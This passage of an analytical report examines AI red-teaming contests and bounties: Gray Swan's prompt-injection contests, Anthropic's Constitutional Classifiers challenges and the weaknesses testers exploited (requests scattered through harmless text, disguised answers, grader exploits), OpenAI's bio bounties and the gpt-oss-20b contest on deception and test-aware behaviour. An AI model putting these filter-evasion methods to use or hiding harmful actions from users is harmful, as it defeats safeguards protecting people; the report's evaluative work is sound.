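The email assistant was a simulation, so a successful attack on it did not count as a report of a flaw in a Microsoft product. MSRC told contestants that their techniques might also work on real systems and referred them to a separate bounty.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, the company that published Circuit Breakers, runs much larger contests on a website called the Arena. Contestants attack AI models, and many of the sponsors are the companies that make those models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a joint paper from Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on a contest held in March and April 2025. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it, and contestants competed for $171,800.

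*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, some of them unreleased. The models played agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk that must not show one patient's records to another. Automated judges ruled first, and contestants could appeal to human experts at AISI. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to commit every kind of violation set as a target. They succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent read, and in 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

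A second contest, in late 2025, focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and showed no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

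On every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. Ozment had looked in OpenBSD for the opposite pattern, in which finding flaws gradually uses up the supply. The contest showed no sign of this, but it was not a good test because nobody repaired the models between attempts. The organisers also removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could score repeatedly with small variations on one attack.

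Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. In October 2026 it relaunched the Arena with the IPI Black contest, which *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes as its largest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios every week until 2 November. Reflection also entered its own model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that contestants attack models inside the software companies use to run agents, and calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind. That description comes from a sponsor, though the prize fund is far bigger than in the earlier contests.

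Companies that pay for a contest have an interest in how their models rank. The paper on the late-2025 contest has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To guard against bias, the organisers gave every contestant a different set of false names for the models, which made it hard to favour or single out one company. They also found no clear link between the number of people who attacked a model and how often it failed.

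The public contests show only part of what Gray Swan's clients learn. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, where the testers are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. Models in the private arenas sometimes have their safeguards removed, while those on the public site always have them in place.

### What happens to the attacks

The SaTML organisers published all 44 defences, every chat and the code of the contest platform, as contestants had agreed in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this with Gandalf, a popular online game with a similar aim, whose owner kept most of the data private. They acknowledge that someone could use the SaTML data to build stronger attacks or to train a model that attacks automatically. However, they consider the risk very limited, because the data concern a narrow task, and think the benefit to researchers is greater. Their argument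 is convincing for a game about six-character strings, since no company depended on the defences that the data exposed.

Publishing the LLMail-Inject attacks carried more risk, because contestants had practised on a filter that companies pay for and on models in general use. MSRC said it published them to help Microsoft and others evaluate existing defences and develop better ones. The second round shows how Microsoft itself could do this. But an outsider who trains a filter on the published attacks can no longer use them to test that filter independently, as happened with WildGuard's public data.

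Gray Swan shared different parts of the data from its late-2025 contest with different groups. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. AISI and its US counterpart received all the data. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but failed on every closed model. The main collection of 2,679 successful attacks is not public, but researchers can ask Gray Swan to run it on a model of their choice.

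The 95 are less dangerous than the rest, but a developer who can download only these learns little about the attacks that matter most. Dziemian and colleagues reran the main collection on every model and found that attacks on well-defended models carried over best to other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

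Gray Swan also used the collection to test a model that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may well have improved the model, but the comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro because contestants had designed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. Contest attacks become a static test set once they are published or stored. Many of them failed even when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally worked on.

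Repeated contests bring in new attacks, so defences are not tested only against known ones. After the spring 2025 contest, the organisers selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark. They also planned a private leaderboard, updated from later contests, to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

### What contests measure badly

Contest results look very different depending on whether the organisers count attempts or goals.

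| Contest | Successful attempts | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaTML, 2024 | 4% of chats | All 44 defences |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | About 3% of attempts | Every violation, on every model |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | About 3% of attempts | From 13 of 37 scenarios (Claude Opus 4.5) to all 37 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The 4% success rate for SaTML is especially easy to misread. It is measured per attempt, and it is low mostly because people tried many times. The published data cover 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence. If practice chats are counted, the team obtained the secret in 610 of those pairings, or 51%.

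The same data can also be used to check whether contestants duplicate one another's work, a question Schneier raised. The 137,063 chats began with 40,878 different messages, and those had only 6,402 different openings of 20 characters. The attacks were therefore much less varied than the total number of chats suggests. Anyone can measure this duplication if the organiser records and publishes every attempt, although Schneier thought an organiser had no way of knowing about it.

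His doubts about who takes part are harder to settle. LLMail-Inject's top prize of $4,000 would have bought 32 hours of an expert's time at his 1998 rate. Yet employees of the security company Trend Micro took second and fourth place, and the second-placed team attributed its result to its experience building prompt-injection detectors. Amateurs have also done well. Kahn reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

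The results could depend heavily on a few contestants. In the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Each of the four most widely effective groups came from a single contestant. The attacks in one group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that contestant, several models might have looked safer. People who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to enter, or to come back later when there is more to steal than a prize, like the burglar in one of Schneier's examples.

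Short deadlines matter most for the targets that nobody breaks. Claude Opus 4.5 was unbroken in 24 of the 37 scenarios, and these are unclaimed prizes of the kind that Schneier distrusted. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario on average, while Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search up to 800 per scenario. The timing of an entry can also distort its score. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, when contestants already had practice, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

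The goals are artificial too, in ways that help attackers in some respects and hinder them in others. Contestants in late 2025 could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action to bring about, which real attackers seldom do. But they had only one chance to influence the agent in each attempt, whereas a real attacker might send it several messages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of security in real use.

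Gray Swan's rankings also have no check on usefulness like the one in the SaTML contest. They list each model's attack success rate without a false refusal rate, so a developer could improve a model's position by making it refuse more harmless requests.

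## Anthropic's public challenge to its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic helped sponsor Gray Swan's contests, and since 2024 it has also paid people to attack its own safety filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. It publishes both refusal rates and attack results, but the two often come from different versions of the filters. The version that resisted attacks longest in the early tests blocked so many harmless requests that it was impractical, and testers found universal jailbreaks in the first usable versions.

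### From written rules to trained filters

The filters are meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to block and what to allow (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with making or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, but allow questions about cooking, cleaning products and school chemistry. Under these rules, the filter should also let through requests for help with other kinds of wrongdoing, such as forging an identity card, and leave those to Claude's own training.

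A language model that has not been trained to refuse requests then writes many questions and answers on each topic. Other software translates and rewords them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the filters on the results and on ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, staff can write new rules and generate new examples without first collecting real attacks. The list of allowed topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones. Adding examples based on it improved the filters' detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about the rest.

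One filter reads the user's message, and another watches Claude's answer as it appears. The output filter updates its score after each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Software cannot take back text that a user has already seen, so by the end of training, the filter's verdict after *t* tokens is its highest score so far:

verdict(*t*) = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ).

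If the scores run 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, the verdict stays at 0.8.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Sharma and colleagues published the method, the chemical-weapons rules, the instructions for grading answers, and the results. Anthropic kept private the weights, the training data, and the separate rules used in its first bounty. The paper omits some details of the method for security reasons. Readers can judge whether the published rules are sensible, but they cannot check how closely a trained filter follows them.

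### The first bounty

HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, ran the first test with Anthropic in 2024. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 after having Claude grade most applicants on skill, effort and ethics. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of those invited as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the filters blocked them at least three times.

Testers knew the general design of the system. They had to find one method that would make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Software graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it covered at least half as many of the expected points as the unguarded model did on average, so if that average was 10 points out of 12, a score of 5 was enough. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the guarded model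 answered, and for most of the bounty programme it let testers resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Its often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is based on the low end of an estimate from usage logs, which was 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies on testers' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

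Whether the filters withstood every universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define one as a method that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field, but Anthropic counted only a method that answered all ten questions. Some of the nine best reports may have come close to meeting the looser definition. Sharma and colleagues argue that these mostly exploited the grader, with answers that contained the expected terms but few usable instructions. They print redacted examples that support this, but outsiders cannot check the rest.

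Another report described an attack that seemed at first to have succeeded completely. Anthropic traced the result to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged the response, and did not count it against the filters. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but in a product the same error would still give an attacker the extra text.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps. If an unguarded model gives the novice a 95% chance of completing each step, the chance of completing them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Based on the best tester's results, they assume that a guarded model gives full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail on 40%, and that partial detail leaves a 50% chance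 of success. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 is 0.77^50, or about two in a million. A universal jailbreak would bring the chance back towards 8%. They call the calculation illustrative, since it treats the steps as independent and a real novice could correct some mistakes.

### Refusals and the automated test

The filters in the bounty were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic reported much lower refusal rates for other versions.

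| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Test of its resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | All four kinds | About 44% | 183 active testers |
| Improved version | All four kinds | About 1.74% | A sample of messages from the bounty |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical only | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | Computer-generated jailbreaks |

On the sample of bounty messages, the attack success rate was 14% for Claude with no filters, 0.5% with the prototype, and lower still with the improved version. But testers had written those messages to beat the prototype, so people attacking the improved version directly might have succeeded more often, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

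The increase of 0.38 points amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. Chemists would notice the filters more, because the filters blocked a further 3.4% of users' harmless conversations about chemistry and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post released with the paper, the automated test used 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 86% of them without filters and 4.4% with the chemical-weapons version of the filters, which raised computing costs by 23.7%. Some of the jailbreaks used disguises that were absent from the filters' training, so the filters were not relying only on memorised examples. The output filter usually acted in time, but in 1.17% of attempts it stopped a harmful answer only after too much of it had appeared.

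This was still a static test set, which Nasr and colleagues later found to be a misleading kind of test. Anthropic also appears to have tuned the filters' thresholds on the same jailbreaks, which would have made the result look slightly better. The public demonstration was the first reported test in which many people attacked a version with a tolerable refusal rate.

### The public demonstration

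From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Each question was a level, and participants used an automated grader to check whether they had passed. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the challenge.

Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They had about 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. In total, 13,960 people had more than 800,000 chats and spent at least 10,000 hours. The smaller group is a better guide to serious effort, but it leaves out everyone who tried hard and did not pass a level.

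Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did on the sixth and seventh. On 9 February, as The Decoder (2025) reported, Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that someone had passed every level but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, after reviewing the entries, Anthropic accepted one as a universal jailbreak. It judged another borderline because the participant had supplied parts of one answer and changed the method considerably for some questions. The other two did not meet its criteria.

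Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the one universal jailbreak of the first generation to "a bug bounty program". This must refer to the demonstration, since the 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreaks and a later test produced four. The label is understandable because by its third day the demonstration offered prizes on terms posted at HackerOne.

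On the first day of the demonstration, VentureBeat reported a website error that let people advance without a jailbreak. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most people ran the grader again. Anthropic calculated that correct grading would have changed 0.26% of the results, and regraded the two participants who had stopped one level short.

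Anthropic argues that participants had an easier task than real attackers, who would have no grader checking whether their answers were right and would face a company that watches for attacks and updates its filters. Anthropic is right about both differences, but real attackers also have more time than the week participants had.

### Pay and judging

Anthropic offered no prize when the demonstration opened. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quoted a Twitter user who accused Anthropic of "having the community do your work for you with no reward" to increase its profits on closed models. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, though the timing suggests that the criticism had some effect. It had already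 defended the demonstration on safety grounds, saying it would test the system under realistic conditions before Anthropic relied on it.

Anthropic paid $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised, so that all four winners received something. That is about $15 for each hour spent by the 339 counted participants, most of whom earned nothing. The first bounty paid about $20 an hour, based on the central estimate of time spent. Both figures are far below the expert rate that Schneier quoted. Low pay does not make the exercise unfair, since volunteers may enjoy the challenge or value the reputation. But a company that saves the cost of expert testing should claim less when nobody wins.

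Anthropic also wrote the questions, built the grader and decided which winning methods were universal. It explained its decision on the borderline entry but did not publish the winning attacks, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Publishing working jailbreaks for chemical weapons would have been reckless, but a panel of outside experts could have reviewed the entries in private.

### Broken in tens of hours

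In May 2025, Anthropic announced its next bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated, unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The bounty was invitation-only so that staff could give quick feedback, and it began with participants from the 2024 bounty. When it closed on 18 May, participants moved to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

The announcement contains no results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that appears to be the same one. The paper does not identify the bounty, but the model and the lower of the top prizes it mentions both match. Testers again had eight questions. The paper classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of them in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities, four of which got answers to all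 eight questions. Testers reported that those four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

The prototype's strictness probably accounts for much of its success in 2024. It withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack while refusing 44% of ordinary traffic, whereas the filters in the later test refused 0.073%. The later testers also had two fewer questions to answer and may have been more skilled, which could explain some of the difference in results.

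### The second generation

Cunningham and colleagues trace the failures to two related weaknesses. The input filter could miss a forbidden request if its parts were scattered through harmless text, and the output filter could miss an answer that made sense only when read with the question. These kinds of attacks also made Claude less capable. On GPQA's hardest questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

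Their remedy was an exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the question. It costs more to run because a larger model has to read every answer, so they put a cheaper filter in front of it and sent only suspicious conversations on. The cheaper filter costs about a third as much as the exchange filter and passes on about 10% of traffic, so together they cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of what the exchange filter would cost alone. Updated models and better engineering brought further savings.

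In the final version, a probe does the first check. It uses calculations that Claude makes anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange filter. The verdict on those conversations combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × exchange filter's score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

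| System | Model protected | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost compared with separate filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
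| Probe, then probe and exchange filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, and the final version comes first, with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The counts are too small to establish that order. At the rate of the system above it in the table, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unremarkable. Even at the rate of the original separate filters, the average would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the test before the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with grading guides, and shifting the rewards towards universal attacks. It is more plausible that the new designs as a group are stronger than the original, since all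 three had about half its rate of vulnerabilities or less.

The zero for the system with a low-compute first filter also leaves out universal jailbreaks that expert testers found outside the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that finding these took substantial effort and automated tools. They thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system, but don't say which. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak in the final version. By then, that version had faced about 1,700 hours of testing, less than half the time that the 339 participants spent on the demonstration.

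The drop in refusals that Anthropic claims also depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. The post reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure is for the 2025 chemical-weapons version, and the sample was too small for the increase in refusals to be statistically significant. Compared with the separate filters in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The large improvement is in the extra computing required, which Anthropic puts at about 1% for the final version, down from 23.7%. This makes it much easier to keep the filters running for everyone.

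### What Anthropic learned from outsiders

Anthropic says less about which outsiders' findings led to which repairs. After the demonstration, it promised to use the results in later versions. The winning methods it described included ways of disguising answers, which exploit one of the two weaknesses that the exchange filter was designed to fix. Cunningham and colleagues say only that "additional testing" revealed both weaknesses. The demonstration may have contributed, but they do not credit it. They also do not report whether the winning attack still works on the new filters.

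Cunningham and colleagues learned from development and human testing that programming errors around a filter can help an attacker as much as errors in the filter itself, and they now recommend testing the whole system. They also found that bounty testers submitted better reports after seeing sample questions and grading guides.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) makes the bounty permanent and offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of questions about biological threats. Accepted testers get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current filters. They can report at any time, which removes the short deadline that weakened the demonstration as evidence. Because they work under a confidentiality agreement, the public learns what they found only when Anthropic chooses to publish it.

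### What a closed filter gains and loses

A company's reports of successful attacks on its own closed filter can be convincing because it has little reason to invent them. Anthropic published its 13 high-risk vulnerabilities even though they made its earlier claims look weaker. That is a reason to give its later figures some credit, but nobody else can repeat the tests on the same filters, search the training data for contamination or examine the attacks that Anthropic judged not to be universal.

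Anthropic can replace a faulty filter for every user at once. Its probe reads Claude's internal activity, which Anthropic says is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than Claude's answers. That advantage probably depends on keeping Claude's weights private, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe failed against an attacker who could compute its score. If someone stole the weights, Anthropic would have to retrain Claude as well as the filter.

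In the variation on Park and Park's model, giving vetted testers free access to a closed filter worked well, as long as the developer fixed the flaws they reported. Anthropic has replaced its filters several times, but outsiders cannot identify a fix for most of the reported flaws.

Anthropic built its bounties around universal jailbreaks, a standard that did not satisfy US officials. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that officials had apparently learned of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which involved asking Fable 5 to fix flaws in software. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended. The dispute was about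 computer security, not the weapons filters, but Willison connected the two because Anthropic was still reporting that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

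## OpenAI's bounties and what invited testers may publish

Anthropic publishes figures from its private bounties, although its testers have to keep quiet. OpenAI runs similar bounties for biology but does not appear to have published any results. But when it invited outsiders to test its systems in a 2025 contest, entrants could publish whatever they found.

| Invitation | What outsiders test | Who may take part | Top prize | What they may publish |
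| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology bounties, since July 2025 | Safeguards against biological misuse | Vetted applicants | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July 2026 | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
| Safety Bug Bounty, since March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | Anyone | Reportedly $7,500 | Not stated in the announcement |
| Security bounty, since April 2023 | Ordinary software flaws | Anyone | $172,000 with bonuses | Details, once OpenAI agrees |
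| gpt-oss-20b contest, August 2025 | An open-weight model | Anyone | $50,000 for each of ten winners | Everything, after the deadline |

### The biology bounties

OpenAI began with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks by itself. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that, in a new chat, would get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes, but a winning prompt also had to avoid setting off moderation, OpenAI's checks on the conversation.

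In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and dropped the prize for using several prompts. It covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, an application for writing software. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. With 18 days left, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent programme for GPT-5.6 and later models. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about changes in scope, so the public may not learn which models the researchers are testing.

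A prompt is more likely to get every answer when there are fewer questions. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each answer, it would get all ten 11% of the time and all five 33%. OpenAI did not explain why it cut the questions or raised the reward. The higher reward could mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that too few good testers were applying.

An unclaimed prize would also be weaker evidence of security than it seems, because OpenAI pays the full prize only for a single prompt that works on all its questions. A real attacker would be willing to reword the prompt for each question, but a tester who has to do that can now get only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic asked for a single method, which testers could adapt slightly from question to question.

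### Reasons for confidentiality, and its costs

Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them from revealing what they learn. In the bounties for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. To prove that a jailbreak works, a tester has to submit the model's answers, and in biology a correct answer may itself be dangerous. It stays dangerous after OpenAI has blocked the jailbreak, whereas proof of a website break-in is of little use once the owner has fixed the flaw. The jailbreak prompt also stays useful to attackers as long as any company's filter misses it. Even the test questions are sensitive, because they suggest which steps in making a weapon experts consider most important.

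These reasons are much weaker for "findings" and "communications", which would include how many testers succeeded and whether OpenAI told them of a repair. Outsiders would see the same announcement with no results whether nobody found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, or one tester found one in the first week, five others found different ones, and OpenAI repaired none of them.

The agreement also stops testers from warning other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. OpenAI could warn them itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They share it privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has ever told another company about a jailbreak found in a biology bounty.

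OpenAI could fill most of these gaps without helping attackers. It could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent, the number of full and partial successes and the date of each repair. Some figures like these are already public for OpenAI's security bounty, which the company Bugcrowd hosts. When DIGIT looked in spring 2026, Bugcrowd listed 417 rewarded flaws, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months.

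### Invited reviewers who did publish

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has also tested an OpenAI model for biological risks and written about it. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the model's release. OpenAI also supplied versions with some or all of the biological safeguards switched off. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reports that an early version without the separate filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused more often.

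SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test, even without the filters. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if someone had got past the filters.

SecureBio published this 15 days after the model's release. Readers can learn from its summary which layer was weak and how the repaired version performed, but the summary contains nothing that would help someone evade screening. Readers can't tell from it how complete the repair was, because a model that passes a retest may still fail on different requests. Still, the public knows far less about any flaw found in the biology bounties.

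The non-profit METR published a more critical review of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the models to be dangerous, to see what an attacker could achieve, and asked three outside groups to review the method. OpenAI said it adopted many of their recommendations, but METR (2025) identified advice that it had not followed. For example, OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, a level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It told METR that it used "a holistic process".

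Both groups are established organisations, which are probably better placed to negotiate over publication than an individual applying for a bounty. Reviewers can also publish a useful report without including a working jailbreak. A bounty tester who has already given OpenAI the jailbreak can do the same if the agreement allows a summary.

Britain's AISI has a more continuous arrangement with OpenAI, which says that the institute began attacking its biology safeguards in May 2025 and that the work is not tied to any one release. OpenAI can therefore have later repairs tested, but the public learns only what the company and the institute decide to publish.

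### A public bounty that excludes jailbreaks

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty to the public for problems other than conventional security flaws. It pays for prompt injections that make an agent do harm or leak a user's data, for ways to bypass account restrictions, and for leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information. It may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500. According to DIGIT, OpenAI rewarded two reports in the first few days, paying an average of $500.

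A reported injection must work at least half the time. This spares staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would still be worthwhile for a criminal. Someone who sent 1,000 agents an injection that worked one time in ten could expect to hijack 100 of them.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people interested in biology to its private bounties. An older version of the security bounty's rules explained that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That fairly describes most jailbreaks, but it also describes prompt injection, which OpenAI does pay for and which Britain's NCSC thinks may never be completely fixed. The number of reports and the harm involved may better explain why OpenAI treats the two differently. A public reward for jailbreaks would attract many reports of rude answers or easily found facts,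 both of which OpenAI specifically excludes, whereas an agent hijacked by prompt injection harms a user who did nothing wrong.

Since the summer, OpenAI has put more money into finding ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in its main products, and up to $172,000 in total for an exceptional one. The top biology reward is less than a third of that total. OpenAI also announced in November that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in attacking its systems using its own models.

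### The contest on gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI took a much more open approach to the smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b. From 5 to 26 August 2025, anyone could look for new flaws in it and compete for ten prizes of $50,000. The rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) allowed contestants to inspect the weights but not change them. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere.

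Each team could submit up to five findings, which stayed private until the deadline so that rivals could not copy them. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, the number of people it could harm, novelty, how easily others could reproduce it, and what others could learn from it about testing methods. They also gave marks for clear writing and for reusable code, which was optional. Contestants therefore had reason to explain a flaw well enough for strangers to check it, which an NDA would prevent.

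Publication was safer here because contestants looked for model behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging work, or acting differently when it detects a test, rather than for weapons recipes. OpenAI had also released the weights, so attackers could already study the model in private.

*Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), by the German research centre MCML, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries, so many people who signed up probably submitted nothing. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by Durner, one of the presenters.

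OpenAI promised in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) to publish a report and a test set based on the confirmed findings. It does not seem to have released either, so most of what the public knows comes from the contestants. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced that its entry was among the ten winners. A related paper by researchers from Holistic AI and University College London gives a detailed example of what contestants were free to publish.

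In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 50 random goals from the HarmBench collection and kept the 38 that gpt-oss-20b refused when asked directly. Their automated attack succeeded on 15 of the 38 (39%). With so few goals, the rate for the whole collection could plausibly be from about 26% to 55%. The researchers had also set the model to reason as little as possible, which may have made it easier to attack. When they ran the model as part of a team of software agents, the attack succeeded on some goals for which it had failed against the model alone. They published the agents' recorded steps online so others could repeat that part of the work.

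Findings about an open model can reveal weaknesses in closed ones. Durner reports that one team's result also held for o4-mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. The contest rules kept findings private only until the deadline and required no further delay for OpenAI to fix o4-mini.

### The SDMI challenge

The rules of the gpt-oss contest and the biology bounties stated in advance whether testers could publish. An earlier challenge led to a legal fight over publication. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics companies, invited the public to break six technologies for controlling copies of recordings. Four were watermarks, faint signals hidden in the music for playback devices to detect. Contestants had about three weeks and received sample recordings but no description of the designs. An automatic checker reported whether they had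 removed a watermark.

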